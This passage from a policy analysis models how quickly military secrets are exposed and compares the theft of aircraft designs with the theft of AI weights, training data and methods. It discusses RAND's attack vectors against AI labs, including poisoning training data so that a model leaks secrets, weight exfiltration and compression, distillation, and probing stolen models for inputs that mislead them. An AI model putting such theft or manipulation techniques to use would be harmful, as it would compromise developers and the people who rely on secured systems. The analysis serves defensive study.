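Recent secrets also look short-lived for a purely statistical reason. Any secret from 2005 that had been exposed by 2015 had lasted ten years or less. Suppose the half-life of secrets had been 20 years throughout. The median life would be about 15 years among secrets created in 1965 and exposed by 2015, but under five years among those created in 2005 and exposed by 2015. Someone comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that secrets had become much shorter-lived.

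To show that secrets now last less time, Swire would need a sample of secrets, with dates, that included those still intact. Instead he lists recent breaches, such as the theft of personnel records on 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. He could still be right, since hackers can now copy in a night what an insider once needed years to carry out of the building. But his evidence doesn't settle the question, and planners can't get a usable number from it.

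### How secrecy depends on numbers

The physicist David Grimes tried to calculate how fast secrets fail. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need far too many people to keep quiet. He assumed that N people know a secret and that each has a small probability p of giving it away in any year, deliberately or by accident. With N constant, the probability L that the secret is out by time t is

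L = 1 − exp(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here φ is the chance that at least one person gives the secret away in a year. Grimes estimated p from three scandals. He assumed that each scandal had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and he used the largest plausible number of people who knew, which makes p as small as possible.

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
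|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which denied syphilis patients treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these rates, a group could keep the risk of exposure below 5% for ten years with up to about 1,250 members, or for 25 years with up to about 500. Grimes concluded that secrets probably last because few people know them, rather than because those people are unusually discreet.

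All three of the secrets Grimes uses were exposed, so his estimates are subject to the journalist's error in the example above. He acknowledges this but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. They may, since 30,000 was the entire staff of the NSA and far fewer people would have known about PRISM, but nobody can check whether the two errors cancel out. His estimates of p also differ by a factor of 60, which is a lot for a number meant to apply to secrets in general.

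The original version of the model also had a mathematical error. The probability that a secret had come out could fall over time as the people who knew it died, even though a secret that is out stays out. Five weeks later, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the risk over time, which did not change his results for groups of constant size. The corrected model still never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know, because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. For a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people, Grimes gets 3.7 years to a 95% chance of exposure, while adding up the individual risks gives about 1.8. The difference disappears for groups of a few thousand.

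The model may also be wrong about how risk grows with the number of people. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to the handbook on secrecy rules, agrees that the risk from spies grows in proportion to that number. But it argues that the risk from careless talk between colleagues, in places such as restaurants and airport lounges, grows with the number of pairs who might talk, which is N(N − 1)/2. A thousand people in one community form 499,500 pairs, while the same people in ten isolated groups of a hundred form 49,500. Dividing a project into compartments in this way would cut the risk from careless talk about tenfold without removing anyone.

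Grimes deliberately counted only people who already knew the secret and left out outsiders who might discover it. This is his model's biggest omission for weapons designs, because hackers committed most known thefts of aircraft data.

### A worked estimate

Adding hackers takes one more term. Let N people have access to a design, each leaking it to an adversary at a rate of r per year, and let H organisations hold copies, each losing its copy to hackers at a rate of q per year. If all these events are independent and their rates don't change, the rates simply add up. The chance of exposure by time t is

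P(t) = 1 − exp(−(Nr + Hq)t).

The median time to exposure, when P reaches one half, is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by (Nr + Hq).

As an illustration, suppose 2,000 people have access, r is 0.00001 (one leak per 100,000 people per year), ten organisations hold copies, and q is 0.03 (a 3% annual risk for each). Insiders contribute 0.02 a year and hackers 0.30, for a total of 0.32, so the median time to exposure is 0.693 / 0.32, or about 2.2 years. With 200 people and one holder at the same rates, the total is 0.032 and the median is about 22 years. The table changes one or two inputs at a time.

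| Case | People | Holders | r | q | Median time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,000 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 2.2 years |
| Fewer people | 200 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 2.3 years |
| One holder | 2,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 14 years |
| Fewer people and one holder | 200 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 22 years |
| Insiders ten times as likely to leak | 2,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 1.4 years |
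| Networks ten times as secure | 2,000 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 14 years |

On these numbers, cutting the staff by 90% barely reduces the risk while ten organisations have the files. If the networks are secure, or there is only one network, insiders make up 40% of the remaining risk.

The F-117 is a rough check on these estimates. A design in the starting case would have about a 4% chance of staying secret for ten years, and one with 200 people and one holder would have about a 73% chance. If the F-117's design did stay secret until 1988, that fits the second case much better than the first, but its networks were very different from those of 2026.

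### Replacing the invented numbers

Data on known spies gives a rough value for r. Herbig counts 67 Americans who began espionage-related offences between 1990 and 2015, about 2.6 a year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) lists 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, which gives a rate of about 0.6 known offenders per million people per year. Counting only the 2.9 million who had access at the time raises the rate to 0.9, while using the 4.9 million cleared in 2012, from FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, lowers it to 0.5. These headcounts come from the end of Herbig's period or later because the government had only recently started publishing them.

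The illustrative rate of ten per million is therefore about 16 times the detected rate. It would be correct if about 15 spies went unnoticed for every one found, which seems high but isn't absurd, since some insiders lasted two decades before being caught. The true rate could also be lower than 0.6, because some of Herbig's offenders had no clearance and authorities stopped about a quarter of all the offenders before they passed anything on. The classification handbook's appendix uses the same figure as the example, one spy per 100,000 cleared people, but as the chance that a person is ever a spy. Over a ten-year career, that is one per million a year. The appendix says its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

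None of these is the rate for engineers on a prized weapon, because the averages include many people whom no foreign service would approach. But r matters little in the starting case, where lowering it from ten per million to 0.6 raises the median only from 2.2 to 2.3 years.

The value of q matters far more, and the data on it is worse. The Senate's 20 intrusions among more than 80 companies come to about 0.25 per company per year. Security Affairs reports that the study relied on interviews with 11 contractors, and if all 20 intrusions happened at those firms, the rate is about 1.8. These were transport contractors rather than aircraft designers, and hackers who get into a network don't always reach a particular file. At the lower rate, the illustrative 3% for q would be right if about one intrusion in eight reached the design. At the higher rate, it would be right if about one in sixty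 did. If every intrusion at the lower rate reached the design, q would be 0.25, and a design with ten holders would stay secret for a median of about three months.

The plausible range for ten ordinary contractor networks therefore runs from a few months to many years, depending on a fraction that nobody has published. The long estimates for enclosed programmes are even less reliable. With 200 people, one holder, the detected rate for spies and a q of 0.003, the formula gives a median of about 220 years. There is no evidence that any organisation has a breach rate that low, and no aircraft design is worth protecting for that long.

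### Where the formula fails

The formula treats breaches at different companies as independent, but a single group may attack a whole industry in the same month, often through the same flaw in the same product. Suppose such campaigns come once every ten years on average, and each has a 30% chance of breaching any given holder. Every holder's annual rate is still 0.03. But a campaign against ten holders gets at least one copy 97% of the time, so nearly all the risk depends on when a campaign comes, and the median time to exposure rises from 2.2 years to about 5.9. If the holders shared a flaw, so that each campaign had a 30% chance of breaching all ten and otherwise breached none, the median would be about 14 years.

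Linked breaches thus make the first theft come later than the formula predicts, but the same campaign would hit other programmes too. An air force could go years without losing anything and then lose several designs in a month, so its experience in the quiet years would be a poor guide to the risk.

The number of people and holders also changes as a programme grows. If a design spends its first two years with 200 people and one holder, then spreads to 2,000 people and ten holders, the median time to exposure becomes about four years from its creation. The Defense Science Board noted in 1970 that strict secrecy may be unrealistic once a system is in service, because so many people know about it.

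Breach rates also differ between networks, so it matters which one holds the file. Variation between holders doesn't bias the estimate if the average rate is right, because the rates add. But an average from ordinary company networks can't be applied to classified networks, for which there is no public count of breaches. The holder with the highest rate usually contributes most of the total risk. One labelling firm with a 30% annual risk exposes a design about as fast as ten careful contractors at 3% each.

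The total rate describes the chance that at least one adversary gets a copy, so a commander planning for war with one country needs that country's share of the rate. For example, Mozaffar Khazaee's emails about jet engines went to Iran, and Su Bin's files went to China. The total would overstate the risk from either country alone unless the two shared what they stole.

If the vehicle detector matched the starting case, its four-year-old footage would have a 72% chance of having been exposed, and its four-week-old weights would have about a 2% chance. The 2% figure holds only if no intruder had access to the network when training finished. A hacker who took the footage last year and still has access can copy the new weights on the day the engineers save them.

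## Whether data, architectures and weights are easier to steal than aircraft designs

The worked estimate assumed that every organisation holding a design was equally likely to lose it, whatever the design consists of, but the parts of a military model differ too much for that. The weights of a small detector are much quicker to copy than an aircraft's drawings, and much easier to use. Yet nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a secret model's weights, and most of what has leaked from AI developers is know-how and training data.

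### The size of each part

Each number in a model's weights is a parameter, and the size of the file is

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A vehicle detector with 50 million parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 100 megabytes. A large language model with a trillion parameters at 1 byte each takes up a terabyte, or 10,000 times as much. The 65 gigabytes of C-17 data that Su Bin's hackers claimed to have taken equal the size of 650 such detectors, but only about a fifteenth of the language model.

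The sending times in the table assume a steady 10 megabits a second, which is slower than most office connections. The table also assumes that each video frame takes 500 kilobytes and shows ten vehicles, and that each label (a name and four coordinates) takes 40 bytes.

| What a thief copies | Calculation | Size | Sending time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture of a detector | A short text file | About 10 kilobytes | Under a second |
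| Weights of a detector | 50 million × 2 bytes | 100 megabytes | 80 seconds |
| Labels for a million frames | 10 million × 40 bytes | 400 megabytes | About 5 minutes |
| C-17 files | The hackers' own figure | 65 gigabytes | About 14 hours |
| A million frames | 1 million × 500 kilobytes | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days |
| Weights of a large language model | 1 trillion × 1 byte | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |

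A long transfer gives security staff time to notice it. Interrupting the theft protects a large model better than an aircraft design. A thief with only half of a weights file usually can't run the model, because every calculation passes through the missing layers, but half a set of aircraft drawings is still useful. The small detector's weights can be copied so quickly that there is hardly time to interrupt the theft.

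Large file sizes have not stopped patient hackers, though. The Chinese military group that Mandiant described took almost 6.5 terabytes from one victim in ten months, and at that rate stealing a terabyte of weights would take about seven weeks. A thief can also shrink the file first. Rounding each parameter to half a byte cuts the language model to 500 gigabytes with some loss of quality, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that harsher compression makes theft easier still.

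Weights are also easier to find than the useful parts of an aircraft design. Su Bin's hackers needed his knowledge of aviation to pick out the C-17 files. A model's weights are usually in one or a few files that are much larger than the surrounding code and have recognisable extensions, so a hacker who knows nothing about drones can search for them.

### Training data

Training data is the largest part of a detector. A million frames take up nearly eight times as much space as the data stolen on the C-17, and Maven's collection contained millions of frames. Raw footage is far larger. Half a million hours of drone video at 4 megabits a second would fill about 900 terabytes, whereas the NSA estimated that Chinese hackers took a total of 50 terabytes from several American aircraft programmes.

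A training dataset's size protects it less than it seems to, because the owner sends the data out for labelling. Whenever engineers want the model to handle a new vehicle or season, they send out another batch of frames. Aircraft drawings also go to suppliers, but a firm that makes landing gear normally gets only the drawings for landing gear, while a labelling firm may get every frame.

The best-documented military example is still Google's use of CrowdFlower's online workers for Project Maven. The Intercept's reporting does not establish how many images passed through the platform or who saw them. Such platforms often show the same image to several people and keep the majority answer. As a rough estimate, if three workers saw each frame and a foreign service controlled 1% of the accounts, it would have seen 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of the frames. With 10% of the accounts, it would have seen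 27%.

The labelling instructions are easier to collect than the frames. They must list the vehicles workers should mark and explain how to tell them apart, so a single planted worker could learn on the first day much of what the model was meant to recognise. An aircraft programme doesn't have to give strangers an equivalent document before work can start.

Commercial data-labelling work has leaked without espionage. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported on photographs that test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had taken inside homes, including one of a woman on a toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent images to the labelling company Scale AI, and workers in Venezuela had posted some of them in online groups where they discussed their jobs. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was tracking projects for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with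 the link could open, some of them marked confidential. Scale AI also works for the Pentagon, but nobody has reported finding military material among those documents.

The developers themselves make similar mistakes. In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft researchers, while publishing material for image recognition, had shared a link that gave access to their entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers, and the link had been public for almost three years. Microsoft said the account contained no customer data. The nearest reported case among military developers is the South Korean researchers suspected of copying files, and nobody has said whether those files included labelled images.

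A thief can open a stolen image dataset on any computer and use it with a published architecture to train a surrogate, a model that imitates one the thief does not have. Training a detector of this size takes a few powerful chips and perhaps some days. The surrogate's weights will differ from the original's, because training starts from random numbers and the thief will make different training choices, but it will have learned from images taken by the same cameras and labelled with the same list of vehicles. Somebody with 65 gigabytes of C-17 files cannot produce a working aircraft by running them on a computer.

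### Architectures and know-how

A vehicle detector often has no secret architecture to steal, because many builders start from a published one. The companies that make the largest models guard the methods that improve a model without more computing power, including changes to the architecture, ways of cleaning data, and training procedures. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, calls these methods algorithmic insights and leaves weights and raw datasets out of the definition. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given standard about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are 16 months ahead needs a quarter of the computing power for the same result.

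The RAND researchers list 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at such methods. Thirty-eight come from an earlier RAND study of model weights, and the researchers added six that matter mainly for ideas. These six are surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, drawing information out of people in conversation, relying on former employees, and tampering with training data so that a company's own model leaks secrets.

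Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but a method is in code on laptops, in slides and chat messages, and in the memory of everyone who uses it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that the mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. People who know these methods also change employers often, and California law makes it very hard for companies there to stop them from joining a competitor.

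The ratings came from 20 specialists in AI and security, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while the rest took part remotely. They judged how feasible each route of attack was for five classes of attacker, ranging from roughly one person with some professional skill, a few days and $1,000 to a thousand experts with years of work behind them, $1 billion and the help of a state. They rated human routes, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference, as highly feasible for all five classes because they thought these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The routes open even to amateurs included former employees, tricked staff, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

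The feasibility ratings don't measure how often theft occurs, and 20 people's judgements can't supply the annual leak rate per person that the exposure formula needs. The count of 44 attack vectors doesn't measure the likelihood of theft either, since one careless engineer may matter more than thirty exotic vectors. The study also concerns the leading commercial laboratories, whereas a subcontractor adapting a public design to find trucks has fewer valuable ideas that could leak in conversation.

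Gilli and Gilli argued that stolen blueprints mainly help countries that can almost build the design themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training recipes, which are of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry them out. But they think some methods are worth more than any single set of weights to a country that already trains large models. A good method can improve every later model the country trains, while stolen weights provide one model that will become outdated.

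### Three leaks of know-how

The known incidents at AI companies mostly involved this sort of material. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The newspaper relied on two people who knew about the incident, and OpenAI has not published a list of what the hacker read.

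While working as a software engineer at Google, Linwei Ding uploaded confidential files from the company's network to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from the files into the notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors told the jury about more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that their expanded indictment cited more than 1,000. The trade secrets the jury considered came to more than 2,000 pages.

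Those pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). No account of the case lists model weights or training data. In one document, a company that Ding had founded in China boasted of experience with Google's platform and promised, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". This was a pitch to investors, like the boasts of Su Bin's hackers, and there is no public sign that the company ever built such a machine.

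The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the uploads, that they would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Chhabria let the trade-secret convictions stand and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

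The third case concerns speech and has not yet gone to trial. On 30 September 2026 an OpenAI team sweeping an executive conference room for surveillance equipment found a recorder, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Someone had hidden the device in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. It was a thumb-sized board that sells for $14, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked for OpenAI since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of eavesdropping.

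OpenAI said it had no indication that the arrested engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*). On 23 November prosecutors wrote that his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of which dealt with "what may be trade secrets". They also found a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership, and thought he had uploaded at least some of the recordings to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

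Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. A few days before the prosecutors' filing, his lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. A judge agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond, according to a CNBC report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

Investigators believe the recorder had been in place for only two days when the team found it. If the prosecutors are right about the rest, recording had been going on in the company for most of the month, so the leak lasted much longer than that one device was in place. The price of the board is weaker evidence for RAND's ratings than it seems, because an amateur with $1,000 could buy 70 of them but would still have to get into the building, and RAND puts insiders in its third class of attacker, alongside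 criminal syndicates.

The complaint also describes a month of questions to an internal AI assistant about OpenAI's meeting rooms and calendars, according to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned that such assistants might show employees information they are not cleared to see. OpenAI used its own models to analyse the device and trace it to an employee.

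### Weights

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025 and described security as uneven across AI companies. None of the incidents reported from then until the end of November 2026 appears to be a confirmed case.

The absence of known weight thefts is weak evidence against Arnold's view that Chinese intelligence probably has access to weights already, because owners miss many intrusions and have little reason to announce the ones they find.

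Some weights have leaked through people who received them legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama language models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, twice the size of the C-17 theft. Within another week the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov had the smallest version running on a laptop. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

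The Llama leak is the clearest demonstration that outsiders can use copied weights, but it was an easy test because Meta had already published the architecture and the code for running the models. A thief with the weights of a secret model might have to reconstruct both, although they are often stored in the same folder as the weights. A detector also needs frames of a certain size and brightness, and the version on board an aircraft may run on only one type of chip. An engineer can usually solve such problems in days or weeks, whereas interpreting a fighter's engine drawings and building the engine takes years and requires a factory.

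Larger models need more equipment to run. A terabyte of weights has to fit into the memory of the chips that do the calculations, and Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes. Eight H200s would barely hold the weights, so in practice a thief needs two eight-chip servers. These cost several hundred thousand dollars or more, which is too much for a hobbyist but affordable for an army. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief with the weights skips the underlying research, and that such a theft could erase years of a country's technological lead.

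Outsiders can gain access to a model without copying it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few large companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Later that month Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had also gained access. Anthropic investigated a report of access through an outside vendor's systems and had detected no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The users could query the model, which is called black-box access, but nothing in the reports suggests that they obtained its weights. The difference matters because a company can quickly end black-box access by shutting off an account, but that would not stop anyone from using copied weights.

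The table lists the six incidents. The last column gives the time from the first known act, or from the first release of the model to outsiders, until the public learned of the incident.

| Incident | What got out | What did not, as far as anyone has reported | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messaging system, early 2023 | Staff discussions of designs | Weights, code | Over a year |
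| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | Over 2,000 pages on chips and supercomputers | Weights, training data | About 22 months |
| Llama, Meta, 2023 | Complete weights | — | About a week |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights | The full-precision version | Not known |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | Weights | Under a month |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 (untried) | Allegedly recordings of meetings | Weights, source code, customer data | About six weeks at most |

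In these six incidents, weights leaked only where the company had already given copies to outsiders. The hacker and the two employees obtained, at most, written or spoken information. Six incidents are too few to prove a rule, and the sample leans towards leaks that became public, because outsiders cannot see stolen weights on a foreign ministry's server. The pattern fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the number of holders mattered more than almost anything else.

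### Weights that fly over the enemy

Adversaries can obtain military detectors from drones that come down in their territory, a risk that neither Meta nor Mistral had to consider. Iran obtained a largely intact American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published a breakdown of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that searches for targets on its own, and identified the Nvidia module that runs its software.

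The formula for exposure can take this in as a third term. Let L be the number of drones that fall into enemy hands each year, and s the chance that the enemy manages to read the weights from any one of them. The total rate becomes

Nr + Hq + Ls,

where Nr is the risk from insiders and Hq the risk from hackers. Suppose an air force loses 50 drones a year and the enemy succeeds with one wreck in fifty. Then Ls is 1.0 a year, against 0.32 for insiders and hackers together in the starting case, and the median time to exposure falls from 2.2 years to about six months. The programme with 200 people and one holder does hardly better. Its median falls from 22 years to eight months, so almost all the benefit of enclosing the design disappears once the drones fly.

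Both new inputs are invented, but losses in a real war are much higher than 50 a year. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Few of those drones carried a trained detector. If all of them had, and the enemy could recover the weights from only one wreck in 100,000, the enemy would still have obtained them about every ten months. The value of s depends on whether the drone encrypts its files, where it keeps the key, and whether the crash destroys the memory chip.

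A detector's weights are much easier to steal from a recovered drone than an aircraft design is from a wreck, because a readable weights file is the whole working model. An enemy can learn about an F-35's materials and parts from its wreck, but not how to make another, and the aircraft is too expensive to lose by the thousand. The detector's training data is much harder to steal this way than an aircraft design, since the drone doesn't carry any.

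### Copying through the answers

Some developers use distillation instead of theft, sending a model a great many questions and training another model on its answers. This requires an account but not the weights, so protecting the weights does not prevent it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, relays Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and describes one network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The figures come from a competitor of the accused firms, and CNAS concedes that outsiders cannot measure how much the practice improved the Chinese models, because that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers. China rejects the American accusations. The evidence of military use is better. *Chinese military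 researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, researchers from a Chinese military unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to run inside military networks, where foreign services were unsuitable. Distillation works much less well on the vehicle detector, because an enemy can hardly query it.

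### Commercial laboratories and the armed forces that use their models

Theft from a commercial AI laboratory, once mainly the laboratory's problem, is now also a military one, because the Pentagon has put commercial models on its classified networks and the companies keep the originals. In July 2026, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

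The military may add only a very small part of the model it runs. Engineers often adapt a large model by training corrections to its weights and leaving the originals unchanged. The most common method, low-rank adaptation, stores the corrections to a d × d table of weights as two d × r tables, and the model adds their product to the original. The corrections take 2dr numbers instead of d². If d is 10,000 and r is 16, that is 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million, or 0.32%. At that ratio, the corrections for a trillion-parameter model would come to about 3 gigabytes at 1 byte each.

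The Pentagon has not disclosed how it adapts its models. If it uses corrections like these, more than 99% of the weights on the classified network are also stored on a company network that the government does not run. An air gap around the Pentagon's copy would not stop a spy from stealing the company's copy. He would lack the corrections, the military's standing instructions to the model, and the secret documents it works with, but he could study the rest at leisure and look for questions or documents that mislead the model.

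The risk of theft for retraining data depends on who handles it. If the military does the retraining inside its own classified network, the examples never reach the laboratory and are exposed only to insiders and hackers who can get into that network. If the company's engineers do the retraining, or a labelling firm prepares the examples, the data leaves the military in the same way Maven's images did. The published contracts are too heavily redacted to show which arrangement is usual.

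Conversations can be as useful to a foreign service as files, because overhearing which model an agency plans to use, and which contractor will install it, shows where to look for the weights. Government officials sometimes met OpenAI's executives in the room where the recorder was found, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a Fortune report. No one has said that any recording includes the officials.

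## What stolen aircraft data was worth to those who took it

A country that steals a fighter's design can use it to build a similar fighter or to find weaknesses in the original, which takes far fewer people and no factory. Most of the public debate is about copying because copying leaves more evidence. New aircraft appear at air shows, where anyone can photograph them, while a country that has learned to track an enemy's aircraft has strong reason to keep that secret.

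### Why drawings are not enough

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* that imitating a weapon is cheaper than inventing it only if the copier can easily get the necessary factories and skills, and can acquire the inventor's know-how before the weapon is out of date. In their view, both conditions held before the First World War, but neither holds for a modern fighter.

They attribute the change to complexity. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of parts, one of the 1950s had tens of thousands, and one of the 2010s has about 300,000. Any part may interfere with another, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. Five hundred parts make about 125,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts make 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Software adds more work. The F-4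 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

Modern weapons must also be built more precisely than older ones. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the skin can spoil its low visibility to radar. Car makers moved into aircraft production quite easily in the First World War, but no car factory works to that standard. Anyone copying a modern weapon now needs equipment and staff that exist only in the arms industry. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for the Soviet Union, helped it learn how Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but it had no milling machines accurate enough to make them.

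The Soviet Union later bought suitable machines, which weakens that example. They came in the early 1980s from the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine, with controllers from Kongsberg of Norway, in breach of Western export rules. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. A country copying a design can be held up for years because it lacks a machine, but it can sometimes buy one abroad.

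The remaining obstacle is tacit knowledge. Engineers choose materials and fasteners by trial and judgement, and often can't explain why one choice works better than another. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruits one gets only a fraction of what they know together. The United States has had this trouble with its own aircraft. It stopped building the F-22 in 2011, and in 2017 the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 aircraft, even though the country already owned the design. Some of that money would have paid for tools and suppliers rather than for recovering lost know-how.

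### The Dreadnought and the J-20

Gilli and Gilli tested their argument on Germany's effort to match the British battleship Dreadnought and China's effort to match the F-22. Dreadnought, commissioned in 1906, made all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany had little access to British technology and only slightly more than a decade's experience of building modern warships, but it matched the design within three to five years. China had far more help in trying to match the F-22, including terabytes of stolen data, an F-117 that had come down in Serbia, Russian engineers to teach its workers, and joint ventures with Western aerospace companies.

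According to Gilli and Gilli, China began developing its J-20 stealth fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017. That is about as long as the F-22 took. They still judged the J-20 inferior, partly because radar could detect it too easily from the side and rear.

The claim that China saved no time on the J-20 depends on the starting date used. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) dates the start of development to 2006 or 2007, and the air force's backing for the Chengdu company's proposal to 2008. The J-20 entered service about nine years after that backing, whereas the F-22 took 14 years from its main development contract in 1991. By that measure China saved perhaps five years, although the early J-20s lacked the engine their designers had intended.

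The cost comparison is also shaky. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20, against $143 million for an F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20%, but those prices give 16 to 30%. Either saving would be modest for a country that had taken so much data, but the J-20's price was a guess by outsiders.

Their evidence on engines is much better. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. The engine meant for the J-20 nevertheless exploded in a ground test in 2015, and the aircraft flew on Russian engines and then on older Chinese ones. At one point the Chinese engines in the J-11, a fighter copied from the Russian Su-27, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27. China had these problems even though it had bought or built under licence much of what it was trying to copy, and its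 engineers could take the originals apart.

### What the critics say

Robert Farley, an American political scientist, doubted that battleships and stealth fighters were comparable. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he wrote that Dreadnought combined existing technologies in a new way that Japan and the United States had also thought of, whereas stealth came from cutting-edge research. He suggested precision-guided munitions as a better modern counterpart to Dreadnought, and thought China had mastered them more successfully than stealth. If Farley is right, how hard a weapon is to copy depends more on its type than on its era, and weapons assembled from familiar parts are still fairly easy to imitate.

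Farley also pointed out that only one country was ahead of China in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* that being second may be of little use, because a stealth aircraft competes directly with enemy radar and a couple of loose fasteners can reveal it. They were also struck by how slowly stealth had spread. A Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and by 2019 no country except the United States had fielded anything like the B-2 bomber.

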